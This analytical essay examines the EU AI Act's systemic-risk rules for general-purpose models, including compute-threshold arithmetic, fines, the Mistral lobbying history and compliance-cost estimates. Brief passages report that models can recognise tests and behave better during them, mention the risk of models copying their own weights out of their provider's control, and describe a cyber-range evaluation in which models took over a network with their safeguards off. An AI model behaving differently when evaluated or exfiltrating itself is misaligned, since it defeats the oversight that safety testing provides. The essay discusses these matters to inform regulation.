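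| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for downstream companies | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and public summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
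| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

### Which models carry systemic risk

The legal definition of systemic risk has three parts. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of its actual or foreseeable effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model.

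The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists examples of systemic risks, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that escape human control, copy themselves or train other models. It also lists disinformation and discrimination, although the code of practice later made assessing some risks optional.

Article 51 places a model in the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also place a model in the category, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists, if it decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

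The Commission bases such a decision on the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the model's autonomy, its access to tools and its number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact through its reach once its provider has made it available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A widely used model trained with little compute could therefore come under the extra duties, but only if the Commission designates it.

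### Calculating training compute

For a large language model, the Commission accepts this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 is there because, for each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

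Suppose a provider trains a model of 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is below the threshold. A model of 400 billion parameters on the same data is well above it:

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

With 15 trillion training tokens, a model crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The smaller model would also cross it if trained on 24 trillion tokens. The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so using their full parameter count in the formula would overstate their compute.

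A provider can instead calculate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time in seconds, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed reached in practice. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 10,000 of these chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days.

The threshold is a total amount of computation, so a provider cannot stay below it by training more slowly. Agence Europe and *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) both wrongly describe it as a measure of speed.

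The total includes compute used outside the main training run. If the provider generates 100 artificial training texts and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, unless the texts are publicly accessible. It may leave out the compute for safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model whose abilities it transfers to a smaller one, a technique called distillation. An estimate need only be accurate to within 30 percent.

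### Notification and objections

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Notification should often come before training starts because, according to Recital 112, the provider has to reserve chips in advance and so knows roughly how much compute it will use.

The provider may argue that its model is an exception. It must provide the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and its extra duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept good safeguards as a reason for an exemption. This is sensible, since safeguards can fail and an exemption would remove the duty to maintain them.

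If a provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can still classify the model as posing a systemic risk and fine the provider. A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

### The extra duties and the fines

Article 55, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, contains the systemic-risk rules. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release and use.

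The provider must also record serious incidents, report them without undue delay, and protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The Commission counts it as a serious incident if someone steals a model's parameters or if the model copies its own parameters out of the provider's control.

These duties last for the model's whole life, which in the Commission's view begins with the main training run. Testing the model once before release is therefore not enough. Later training by the same provider counts as part of the same model, so the duties carry over to new versions.

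The Act has no list of tests a model must pass and no level of risk above which release is illegal. It also does not give academic researchers a right to test the leading models, or provide for independent auditors to oversee the companies' own tests. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from AI, told Science|Business' *AI Act agreement gets mixed reaction from European tech* (2023) that he would have liked both.

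The maximum fine for a provider is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could pay up to €3 billion. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in theory pay €15 million, three quarters of its turnover, so the fixed amount threatens a small provider far more than a large one. The Commission can also demand safeguards or order a provider to recall a model, which might cost a large company more than any fine.

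### Why the duties fall on the provider

The case for these rules starts with the fact that many products can share one model. If the model behind Tandem's scribe has a security hole, a bank's chatbot built on the same model may well have it too. Hacker warned that weak security in the underlying model could open "backdoors" into many different applications.

This is a good argument for duties on widely used models, but compute does not measure how widely people use a model. A model with millions of users can be below the threshold, leaving its provider with no cybersecurity duty under these rules. Users can also catch some faults before they do harm, as when clinicians correct an invented symptom in a note from Tandem's scribe. They could not find a hidden security hole by checking notes, so the argument is strongest for faults that users cannot see.

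Supporters also argue that **only the provider can test and correct the model**. They are right about correction, since a company like Tandem cannot retrain the model it rents. But outsiders can test a model if the provider gives them access, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, regularly tests advanced models this way. It therefore makes sense to hold the provider responsible for corrections, but its knowledge of the model is a poor reason to let it assess its own work.

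Carey rightly worries that the companies that create systemic risks also help to define them, through the code of practice and their own risk assessments. The Commission can limit this problem by evaluating models itself, but only if it has enough skilled staff to find what a provider has missed.

Testing has become harder for everyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes models that can tell a test from real use and so may behave better during tests. Providers can still examine more than their customers can, including a model's internal workings, but a good test result is weaker evidence of safety than it was in 2023.

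**The burden would otherwise fall on smaller companies.** Hacker made this argument using the economics of law concept of the "least-cost avoider", which holds that the duty to prevent a harm should fall on whoever can do it most cheaply. If fixing a fault in the model costs €1 million and each downstream company can work around it for €10,000, fixing the model is cheaper overall when there are more than 100 downstream companies.

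The European DIGITAL SME Alliance had already argued that self-regulation would burden its members. Its president, Oliver Grün, welcomed the rules on models because they would let small firms "innovate and compete on a more fair basis". Hacker also cited The Future Society's estimate that compliance would add about 1 percent to the cost of developing models somewhat below the threshold.

The argument is stronger for Article 53 than for Article 55. Tandem benefits from clear documentation every time it builds a new feature, but much less from a test for biological weapons, because nobody expected Tandem to run that test. Tandem also still has to check the scribe's notes for missing drug allergies.

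Another reason for the rules is that **the provider does not bear most of the harm**. A provider earns money when it releases a powerful model early. If someone uses the model to shut down a hospital network, the harm falls on the hospital and its patients, who may never have been the provider's customers. The provider will therefore tend to spend less on prevention than it would if it bore the whole loss.

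The provider has some reason to be careful, because a scandal drives away customers and courts may award damages. Liability law could in principle provide the remaining incentive, but victims would have to prove that the harm would not have happened without the model, and the damage from a large disaster could exceed everything the company owns. Duties before release therefore make more sense for that kind of harm than for an ordinary mistake that a court can put right. A fine of three percent of turnover is large for an unreported incident but very small compared with the damage from an epidemic.

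### Dangers that come from capability

The three governments' position is hardest to defend for dangers that don't come from an application anyone chose. For example, a provider that trains a model to write and repair software also teaches it much of what an attacker needs to know, and the model has that ability whether the provider sells it as a coding assistant or a tutor.

In 2023 there was little evidence for such dangers, so lawmakers were acting partly on predictions. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* notes that most of the risks OpenAI had listed for GPT-4 already existed in smaller models, and that nobody had observed a model replicating itself.

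Much of that forecast has since come true for cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that the two OpenAI models took over its most difficult simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken over that network.

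The result has limits because the institute switched off the models' safeguards, no one defended the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. A company with an alert security team would be harder to attack, and defenders can use the same models to find their weak points first. But the test measured what the models can do without safeguards, which is what matters if someone steals them, so it is a strong reason for the duty to protect their parameters.

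The evidence on biological weapons is less direct, because no one can ethically run the full experiment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. That is much weaker evidence than a test showing that the models would help, but the developers, who knew their products better than anyone, took the possibility seriously enough to restrict them.

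Capability is the best of the five reasons for placing special duties on the most advanced models. The other four are good reasons to regulate models in general, but they apply about as well to a popular model of average ability. The capability argument also counters the claim that risk lies only in applications, because an attacker would ignore rules on use.

### The charge of circularity

The definition of systemic risk appears circular. A model has systemic risk if it poses risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and high-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced models. Carey calls the definition "recursive", and *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* finds the definitions "tautologically structured". *Top 10 impacts EU AI Act obligations general purpose models* says the definition appears circular "at first glance", but that its references to public health, safety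 and fundamental rights hint at what legislators feared, and that recital 110 gives examples.

The milder view is closer to the truth, because the definition is relative rather than circular. Evaluators can compare a new model with the best existing ones, just as someone with a stopwatch can check whether a runner is as fast as the fastest runners.

A different fault of a relative definition is that it gives providers no measure of how much danger is too much. The Commission says that it has no fixed level of capability in mind and that the level will change over time. Suppose a model released in 2026 can help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack. By 2028 it may be far behind the best models, and its provider could ask the Commission to accept that it is no longer among the most advanced, even though it could help the amateur just as much as before. The Commission's answer is that society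 may have adapted by then, for example by repairing the software that the model could attack. That is plausible for some cyberattacks, but much less so for biological weapons.

The word "specific" causes a second difficulty. Recital 110 lists disinformation as a systemic risk, but small models can produce it too, so a strict reading of "specific" would exclude it. The definition only makes sense if "specific" covers familiar risks that grow much worse in advanced models, and the Act would be clearer if it said so.

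Carey goes further and argues that this uncertainty defeats the purpose of the law. He contrasts AI with finance, where systemic risk usually means that one institution's failure brings down others, and where regulators can study past crises. AI regulators have no such history. He accepts that general-purpose AI needs regulation but concludes that the Act needs clearer concepts. However, a company can calculate its training compute, so it faces less uncertainty about whether it must notify the Commission than he suggests.

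### Is compute a poor measure of risk?

The Act uses compute mainly to identify which companies to ask for safety tests, a choice the regulator must make before it has any results. Compute is a poor measure of risk, but a provider can estimate it before training begins, with almost no effort. Benchmarks require a finished model, and the number of users is known only after release.

Recital 111, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets a higher standard by saying that thresholds "should be strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Compute met that standard reasonably well in 2023, when the models trained with the most compute were generally also the most capable. Carey objects that a model below the compute threshold could still be dangerous in critical infrastructure. The Act's rules on high-risk uses address that particular case, because they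 cover AI in critical infrastructure whatever model it runs on.

More serious is that developers keep learning to do the same with less. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take:

- about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP after one year;
- about 2.8 × 10^23 after two years;
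- about 4.6 × 10^22 after three years.

The last figure is below even the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. If the estimate holds for the years since the deal, a developer could now match the best models of December 2023 without reaching either threshold. The true rate is uncertain and may be lower for small models, but even a threefold yearly gain would bring the figure below 4 × 10^23.

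Anthropic's experience supports the same conclusion. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that were the most capable in the world at the time. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25, so its systemic-risk rules may still cover these models. But the 10^26 threshold suggested in the July 2023 paper would have missed them.

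Distillation adds to the problem because a provider can leave the parent model's compute out of its count. A small distilled model may therefore have much of a large model's ability and stay below the compute threshold. The Commission could still designate it under Annex XIII, but only if someone notices how capable it is.

The threshold also covers more models than it did in December 2023, when Hacker could name one with certainty. Carey reports an estimate of around 25 in 2025, all from private companies. If negotiators had chosen 10^24, as Hacker recommended, the extra duties would have covered about 63 models by the end of 2024. Fewer companies are affected, since one company often has several models. In early 2025 the Commission put the number of companies at "a handful".

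There seems to be no reliable public count for 2026. Many companies do not publish their training compute, and Kaplan says outsiders have typically overestimated Anthropic's, so some models in the 2025 count may be below the threshold. This matters little for the law, because a provider has to use its own figures.

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without a full new law. Its July 2025 guidelines still used 10^25, and there is no sign that it has changed the number since. A change would be awkward because the two problems call for opposite corrections. The Commission would have to raise the threshold as training runs grow to cover only the most advanced models, but lower it every year to cover every model as capable as GPT-4 was in 2023. If it kept lowering the threshold, the rules would soon apply to universities and small start-ups.

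A single compute threshold cannot both exclude ordinary large models and catch dangerous smaller ones. The Commission could keep 10^25 floating-point operations as a simple first filter, exempt models above it that turn out to be ordinary, and designate smaller ones whose test results are alarming. The Act already allows this, but the Commission would have to examine models individually and find the dangerous smaller ones without notification from their providers.

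## 2024: the claim that lighter rules would protect European AI companies

The deal of 8 December 2023 still needed approval from EU governments and Parliament when President Macron attacked it three days later in a speech in Toulouse. He said Europe risked regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent", according to Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says*. He added that the British would not have the same restrictions, and that Europe would have to revisit the rules if it lost "leaders or pioneers" because of them. British companies have the same duties when they sell in the EU, which weakens his comparison.

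Akin's *Germany, France, and Italy to Agree on Common Position* (2023) reports that the German digital minister, Volker Wissing, objected on 27 December that the strict hurdles for large models would make competition unfair for new entrants and smaller companies. The strict duties began at 10^25 FLOP, and no European start-up was known to have trained a model that large, so his worry makes more sense if it was about the future. Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) reports that France thought the threshold was too low. Mistral could be expected to cross it as it grew, but by then it could also afford to comply.

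### How the governments came to approve the text

France, Germany and Italy were still looking for a common position at the end of December. They could have tried to recruit the fourth government they needed to block the Act, or to trade their votes for concessions, such as the regular review of the law that Macron had suggested.

Germany gave way first. Wissing's coalition partners did not share his opposition, and on 30 January the newspaper Handelsblatt reported that he had dropped it after a compromise (IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act*). Italy had no leading AI start-up to defend, and it wanted to avoid a quarrel while it held the presidency of the G7, where AI was an important topic. The French government was divided, according to an article by the Euractiv journalist Luca Bertuzzi, excerpted on cur.at. The economy ministry disliked the text, but the culture ministry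 wanted to protect copyright holders and the interior ministry was happy with the exceptions for the police. France and Italy would have needed at least two more governments to block the Act without Germany.

The governments' ambassadors unanimously approved the text of the Act on 2 February 2024. Accounts of what France got in return differ. The Reuters journalist Foo wrote that it had secured "strict conditions" to protect business secrets and reduce the administrative burden of high-risk systems. Open Future wrote that France had dropped both of its remaining objections to the rules for general-purpose models, one about the threshold and the other about the copyright summary. A source told Agence Europe that the text had changed little at the last minute. These accounts are consistent if the conditions concerned how the Commission would apply the Act, as Bertuzzi's article suggests.

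Parliament passed the Act on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions (Kroet, 2024, *Lawmakers approve AI Act with overwhelming majority*). The Council formally adopted it in May.

### Microsoft's investment in Mistral

On 26 February, between the ambassadors' vote and Parliament's, Microsoft announced that it had invested €15 million in Mistral and would soon offer Mistral's models on its cloud service Azure. A Microsoft spokesperson said the investment would convert into equity in Mistral's next funding round, according to *Microsoft's deal with Mistral AI faces EU scrutiny*, a Reuters report carried by RTÉ.

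The sum was small. Mistral was valued at over $2 billion in December, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Mistral AI*, and at that price €15 million would have bought less than 1 percent of the company. Mistral probably cared more about the infrastructure, since the partnership let it train its models on Microsoft's servers and sell them to Microsoft's customers.

Members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act were angry. Brando Benifei, one of the two rapporteurs, said the news showed "that it was good not to water down our ambition" on the safety of models with systemic risk. He called the lobbying by companies like Mistral "legitimate but strong". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said the story about European champions seemed to have been "a front for American-influenced big tech lobby" and that "European regulators have been played". Alexandra Geese, a German Green, said the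 deal raised questions about the conduct of Mistral and the French government. She wanted an investigation into the concentration of money and power.

Mistral and Microsoft declined to comment to Reuters, and the French government did not immediately respond. The Commission said the next day that it was analysing the agreement as part of a wider review of competition in generative AI (Associated Press' *Microsoft’s tie-up with French startup Mistral AI is getting antitrust review* (2024)). Green members also asked commissioners Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying.

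The best evidence on that question came in June, when Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the investment talks had taken "some months of work" (Bertuzzi, 2024, *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*). If "some months" means three or more, the two companies were talking by late November 2023, just after the three governments published their proposal for self-regulation. If it means two, the talks began after the December trilogue but before France gave up its resistance. The talks therefore almost certainly overlapped with the lobbying, and probably with the decisive weeks of November.

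This overlap does not prove coordination, however. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that people involved in the negotiations noticed Microsoft, Google and other large companies lobbying less towards the end, and concludes that Mistral had done the "dirty work" for them. But Microsoft may have seen that the French government was already making its case. Mistral's founders had also signed the companies' open letter in June 2023, eight months before the deal, so they probably did not get their opinions from Microsoft.

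### The national-champion argument

The governments of Germany, France and Italy had written in November 2023 that Europe needed rules under which its companies could emerge and "carry our voice and values in the global race of AI" (text in Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*). The argument was that Europe, to be independent, needs its own developer of leading models, which can catch up with OpenAI and Google only if it is free of costly safety duties.

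The Microsoft deal is poor evidence that the people who made this argument were insincere. A founder can honestly believe that regulation will cripple his company and still accept an American partner's money and servers. The deal may even support the first half of the argument, because it shows how short a European developer was of computing power and customers.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, had also argued on principle, not only for his own company. In a November 2023 statement quoted by Willison (2023), he compared models to the programming language C, which nobody regulates even though people write malware in it. The comparison is not very good, since C does not write the malware for them, but Microsoft's investment in Mistral has no bearing on its merit.

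The deal is stronger evidence against the claim that an exemption would make Europe independent. By December Mistral had obtained much lighter duties than Parliament first wanted, and less than three months later it was relying on an American company for infrastructure and sales. An exemption saves legal fees and engineers' time on testing, but it does not provide chips or data centres. The three governments' proposal would also have exempted OpenAI from the same duties, so it would have helped Mistral catch up only to the extent that those duties were a greater burden on a small company.

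The governments had themselves objected to an earlier plan that would have bound only the major, mostly American providers to a code of conduct, because customers might then trust smaller European providers less (The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*). The objection was sensible, but it implies that a safety duty can help a company sell its model, which contradicts the view that such duties are purely a cost.

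### What became of Aleph Alpha

Both companies soon accepted the Act. Mensch told Le Monde that in its final form it was "perfectly manageable for us", although he still opposed having to disclose business secrets. Jonas Andrulis, the founder of Aleph Alpha, called it "fine" and credited improvements "on the finish line". Because both men were describing a text they had helped to soften, their remarks do not show that their companies could have coped with Parliament's original Article 28b, but they do make it difficult to blame the final Act for what happened next.

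Aleph Alpha soon stopped trying to build leading models and turned to software that helps companies and public authorities use AI. In January 2025 a Bloomberg report in Fortune said that a year earlier Europe had several start-ups that could plausibly compete with OpenAI and Google. The report said only Mistral was left, because well-financed rivals in Germany and Britain had "sputtered or stopped making major models".

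Aleph Alpha changed course before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, so the cost of complying with them was not the reason. Fear of future costs might have put investors off, although Mistral faced the same law and its investors valued it at €5.8 billion in 2024.

In September 2026 Aleph Alpha agreed to merge with Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses. The combined company will be called Cohere and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). The deal is reportedly worth $20 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). When the plan became public in April, the German retailer Schwarz Group intended to provide €500 million (ServerNews, 2026, *Cohere и Aleph Alpha договорились о слиянии*).

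Cohere (2026) advertises the merger as a "transatlantic" route to digital sovereignty. That description is fair if sovereignty means having an alternative to American suppliers, but the merged company is very different from the German champion that ministers were defending in 2023.

### Mistral's money and its Large 4 model

Mistral's main problem after the Act was money. In January 2025 OpenAI was reportedly valued at $157 billion, about 26 times as much as Mistral, and Anthropic at $60 billion, about 10 times as much. Jean de La Rochebrochard, one of Mistral's investors, told Bloomberg that the company had to get by with fewer people and less computing power than its rivals, because otherwise "you're doomed".

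In September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers, Mistral announced that it had raised €3 billion, 200 times Microsoft's investment, at a valuation of more than €21 billion (Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*). The signatories of the 2023 letter had predicted that investors would withdraw their capital from European AI. Investors instead put more money into Mistral, though nobody can say how much it would have raised without the Act.

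On 6 October 2026 Mistral released a preview of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, and on 29 October it let anyone download it. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, so the company no longer needs Microsoft's servers for its most important work, though it still needs American chips. Large 4 is among the best downloadable models for programming but well behind the best closed ones. It scored 41 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 60.9 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026).

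Nolan also reports that in June 2026 an American export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for nearly three weeks. The suspension makes the fear of dependence look well founded, and Mistral now tells banks, manufacturers and hospitals that nobody can cut them off from a model they have downloaded. This is a strong reason for Europe to want its own developers, but a weaker reason to exempt them from safety testing, because Mistral built Large 4 while the Act was in force.

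### Do the systemic-risk rules cover Mistral?

The answer depends first on training compute. Large 4 uses only 49 billion of its trillion parameters to process each token, so the Commission's approximation gives:

6 × (49 × 10^9) × D = 10^25 FLOP

D, the number of training tokens, comes to about 34 trillion. The true number does not seem to be public, but the hardware allows a second estimate. Training took roughly two months, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. At top speed for 60 days, the cluster would have done:

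3,800 × (2.5 × 10^15) × (60 × 86,400) ≈ 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP

Large 4 would have stayed below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP only if the chips averaged less than about a fifth of their top speed, and large training runs usually average more than that. Mistral also continued training for three weeks after the preview, which added to the total. Large 4 is therefore probably above the threshold, and the Act presumes that such a model carries systemic risk.

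It is less clear whether the company's earlier models reached the threshold. Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 of Nvidia's older H200 chips. At half their top speed, these would have needed about 78 days to reach the threshold, but Franzen does not say how long the training took. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, names models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic as examples of the systemic-risk category. It names none from Mistral, but its list is not meant to be complete.

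Neither Mistral nor the Commission appears to have announced how it classifies Large 4. Mistral signed the code of practice in July 2025, the same month it called for a delay to the Act. Its signature does not show how the model is classified, because Aleph Alpha signed too (Kris Yotam's wiki's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

So France was probably right in early 2024 that its champion, Mistral, would exceed the threshold. But by October 2026 Mistral, once a start-up of about 20 people, had a science team of roughly 300 and was already doing some of what the systemic-risk rules require. Before releasing the weights, it gave security companies, selected partners and state authorities a less restricted version so that they could look for dangers. Mistral reports that the final model refused an average of 96.6 percent of malicious requests for help with hacking, although anyone who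 downloads it can try to remove that safeguard.

Mistral could still contest the classification in the notification itself, as Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers* explains. The gap of almost 20 points on Terminal-Bench would help, since the Act compares a model with the most advanced ones. Mistral's marketing would not help, because it advertises that the preview scored 82 percent, the highest of any model, on a test of reproducing and repairing a real software vulnerability. The preview ranked first partly because several leading closed models refused to do the task.

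## What the evidence since 2023 says about safety rules and competitiveness

In September 2024, a month after the AI Act entered into force, Mario Draghi published the report that made competitiveness the EU's leading aim. Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and prime minister of Italy, wrote it at the request of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. Until then, opponents of strict AI rules had offered predictions but few figures. More evidence has appeared since, though much of it concerns laws other than the AI Act.

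### Draghi on AI rules

In *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), Draghi says that the EU economy specialises in mature technologies. EU companies spent €270 billion less on research and innovation in 2021 than American companies. He gives many causes, including fragmented markets, expensive energy, too little finance for growing companies, a shortage of skills and too much regulation.

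He counts about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators. As an example, he cites the AI Act's extra duties for models above the compute threshold, which some of the most advanced models already exceeded. He concludes that only larger companies, often from outside the EU, can afford to comply with so many rules, and that young companies may decide not to operate in the EU at all.

Draghi's example does not support his conclusion well, because the models known to be above the threshold in 2024 came from the large foreign companies he thought could afford the rules. He also doesn't estimate the cost of the duties in that passage. The number of laws is a poor substitute for an estimate, since one EU law can replace 27 national ones.

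Draghi had better figures for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed companies' use of personal data since 2018. He estimated that compliance costs small and medium-sized companies up to €500,000 a year and large ones up to €10 million, according to *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union’s digital deregulation push* (2025), a paper from the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel.

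Draghi's recommendations were milder than his reputation suggests. He praised the ambitions of the GDPR and the AI Act but warned that their complexity and overlaps could hold back European AI (heise online's *Draghi competition report*). He asked for simpler data-protection rules, applied uniformly in every country and with no overlaps with the AI Act, as IAPP reported. He also wanted to exempt small companies from rules that only large ones can follow. A year later he went further and called for a pause in the Act's rules for high-risk uses.

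The complaint that the EU's digital laws overlap has support. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study for Parliament's industry committee, found that each law is well targeted but that the combination is very complex. That is a reason to simplify the laws, but it has little to do with whether OpenAI should test a model for the ability to help someone make biological weapons.

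Much of what Draghi proposed for AI concerned computing and data rather than regulation. He wanted to expand the EU's public supercomputers and open them to start-ups, and to help companies in the same industry pool data for training. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) lists connectivity, computing infrastructure and electronics among his priorities.

### The cost to a model developer

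In December 2023 The Future Society, the think tank whose estimate Hacker had cited, published its calculation of what safety duties would cost a developer. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) covers three kinds of work under Parliament's Article 28b, which it used because that was the strictest text still under negotiation.

The first is internal evaluation. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the study assumes that the developer employs five more people for three months. Three are legal or operations staff on €200,000 a year, and two are researchers on about €425,000, the highest salary the authors could find in an advertisement for such work:

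(3 × 200,000 + 2 × 425,000) × 3/12 = €362,500

Each tenfold increase in compute adds a third to the time the work takes. At 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the final Act, the work takes four months and costs about €483,000.

The second is external evaluation. Outside experts work for ten days at $3,000 a day (about €27,600) and charge another €30,000 in fees, while the developer's own staff spend time worth about €34,400 on helping them. The study expects half of the models at this level to fail and need a second evaluation, so it multiplies the sum by 1.5:

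(27,600 + 30,000 + 34,400) × 1.5 = €138,000

The third is technical documentation and a quality management system, a set of written procedures for checking the company's own work. These cost €360,000 at every level of compute. The total at 10^25 FLOP is therefore:

483,000 + 138,000 + 360,000 = €981,000

The study compares this with the €234 million it would take to build the model, and gets 0.42 percent. The percentage falls steeply as models grow, because investment rises much faster than compliance costs:

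| Training compute | Chips and other hardware | Staff | Electricity | Compliance | Compliance as a share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €19 million | €41 million | €0.09 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €192 million | €41 million | €0.86 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,942 million | €41 million | €8.7 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

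These percentages depend heavily on how the study counts the cost of chips. Hardware makes up 82 percent of the investment at 10^25 FLOP, and the study assigns its full purchase price to one model, although the owner can later train other models with it. The study argues that money for chips is the real bottleneck, and that cloud companies often cannot rent out enough of them at once. The full purchase price is a fair measure of what it costs to enter the market, but it greatly overstates the cost of one more model to a company that already has the chips.

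The same €981,000 is about 3.3 percent of a €30 million training cost, which fits the Commission's estimate for this level of compute. That percentage is almost eight times the study's figure. A middle estimate would keep the study's staff and electricity costs but include hardware costs only for the time the model uses the hardware. If the hardware lasts four years and training takes three months, the model's share of the hardware cost is €12 million, the total cost is about €54 million, and compliance is 1.8 percent of that total.

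The study's assumption about staff costs also fits large developers better than small ones. It applied half of OpenAI's 2022 staff costs, or €41 million, to every model. A start-up with twenty people on €200,000 a year would spend €4 million on staff. If it trained a model at 10^24 FLOP, compliance would come to about 3.5 percent of the investment, instead of 1.34 percent. Such a company avoids most of this compliance work under the final Act because its model is below the threshold.

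### What the estimate leaves out

The study assumes that many models will fail their first external evaluation and includes the cost of a second one, but not the cost of repairing the model in between. If the repair means retraining part of the model, it could easily cost more than both evaluations.

Delay is probably the largest omission. Four months of internal evaluation adds no delay if it runs alongside training, but the finished model can only be tested afterwards. If a model would earn €5 million a month before a better one replaces it, a month's delay would cost €5 million in lost sales, five times the whole compliance bill. Withholding the product from Europe altogether would cost the developer even more.

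The study also leaves out legal risk and the upkeep of the quality management system. The maximum fine is at least €15 million, and even a 1 percent chance of a fine that size has an expected cost of €150,000. A cautious company will spend money on lawyers to reduce that risk. The final Act also added a duty to report serious incidents, which was not in Article 28b.

Other assumptions push the estimate up. It uses San Francisco salaries, which the authors put at two to three times European ones. The authors also assume that the five evaluators would be hired in addition to the testing team that every affected company already has. A developer that already tests its models well could assign some of the work to existing staff.

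The authors favoured regulation, called the costs "negligible" and recommended stricter binding rules for models from 10^24 FLOP upwards. But readers can check their arithmetic, and even the less favourable comparisons put direct compliance costs in the low single digits as a percentage. The estimate of €981,000 is about 0.03 percent of the €3 billion that Mistral raised in September 2026. It is good evidence that paperwork and testing alone would not ruin a company able to train such a model, but it provides no evidence about delay.

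Public estimates of the cost of the adopted systemic-risk rules are hard to find. Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use figures from 2021, before the EU had planned any duties for general-purpose models.

### Where the 17 percent comes from

The best-known of these figures is that the AI Act adds 17 percent to the cost of AI, but papers describe it differently. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) gives it as up to 17 percent of an AI system's total expense, while *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives it as an overhead on development costs.

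The figure comes from a study for the Commission by Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. They imagined a single AI product, which they called an "AI unit", that costs €170,000 to develop. Then they estimated what it would take to meet five requirements for high-risk uses:

- checking the training data, €2,763;
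- documents and record-keeping, €4,390;
- information for users, €3,627;
- human oversight, €7,764;
- robustness and accuracy, €10,733.

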